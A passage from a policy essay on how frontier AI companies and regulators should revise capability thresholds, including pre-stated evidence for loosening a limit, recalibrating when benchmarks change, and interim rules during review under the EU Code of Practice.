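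A company can easily tailor its reasons for changing a threshold to a result it has already seen, so it should also state in advance what evidence would justify a change. Suppose the company with the limit of 60 may want to raise it to 70. It could announce that it will do so only if two independent uplift studies, each large enough to detect a 10-point gain, find no such gain among novices who use models scoring between 60 and 70. If its next model scores 63, everyone can check whether those studies exist. The Code requires companies to describe how they will update their frameworks, but Measure 1.3 doesn't require them to specify this kind of evidence in advance.

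Changing a test can also change a threshold. If a company replaces a benchmark with a harder one and keeps the threshold at 60, it has loosened the threshold. Before switching, it should run several older models on both benchmarks. If models that scored 40, 50 and 60 on the old benchmark score 22, 30 and 38 on the new one, the equivalent threshold is 38.

Finally, the procedure needs a rule for what applies while a threshold is under review. If the proposal is to loosen a limit, the old limit should stay in force until the review is finished. If the proposal is to tighten it, the regulator should be able to apply the stricter limit at once, with an expiry date so that it doesn't become permanent without a proper review. Alert levels can be changed more freely than limits.

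The chairs recommended a similar combination for the Code itself: regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates that take effect immediately in very rare cases. Two years gives companies some predictability, but it is a long time in a field where records can last two months. Keeping the Code current therefore depends largely on whether the Commission is willing to use emergency updates.

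An interim rule is most necessary when a threshold is unfinished. Anthropic could have kept its cyber category and adopted a provisional trigger, such as a model fully completing an independent cyber range for the first time, until it settled on a better one. Mythos Preview would have met that trigger in April.
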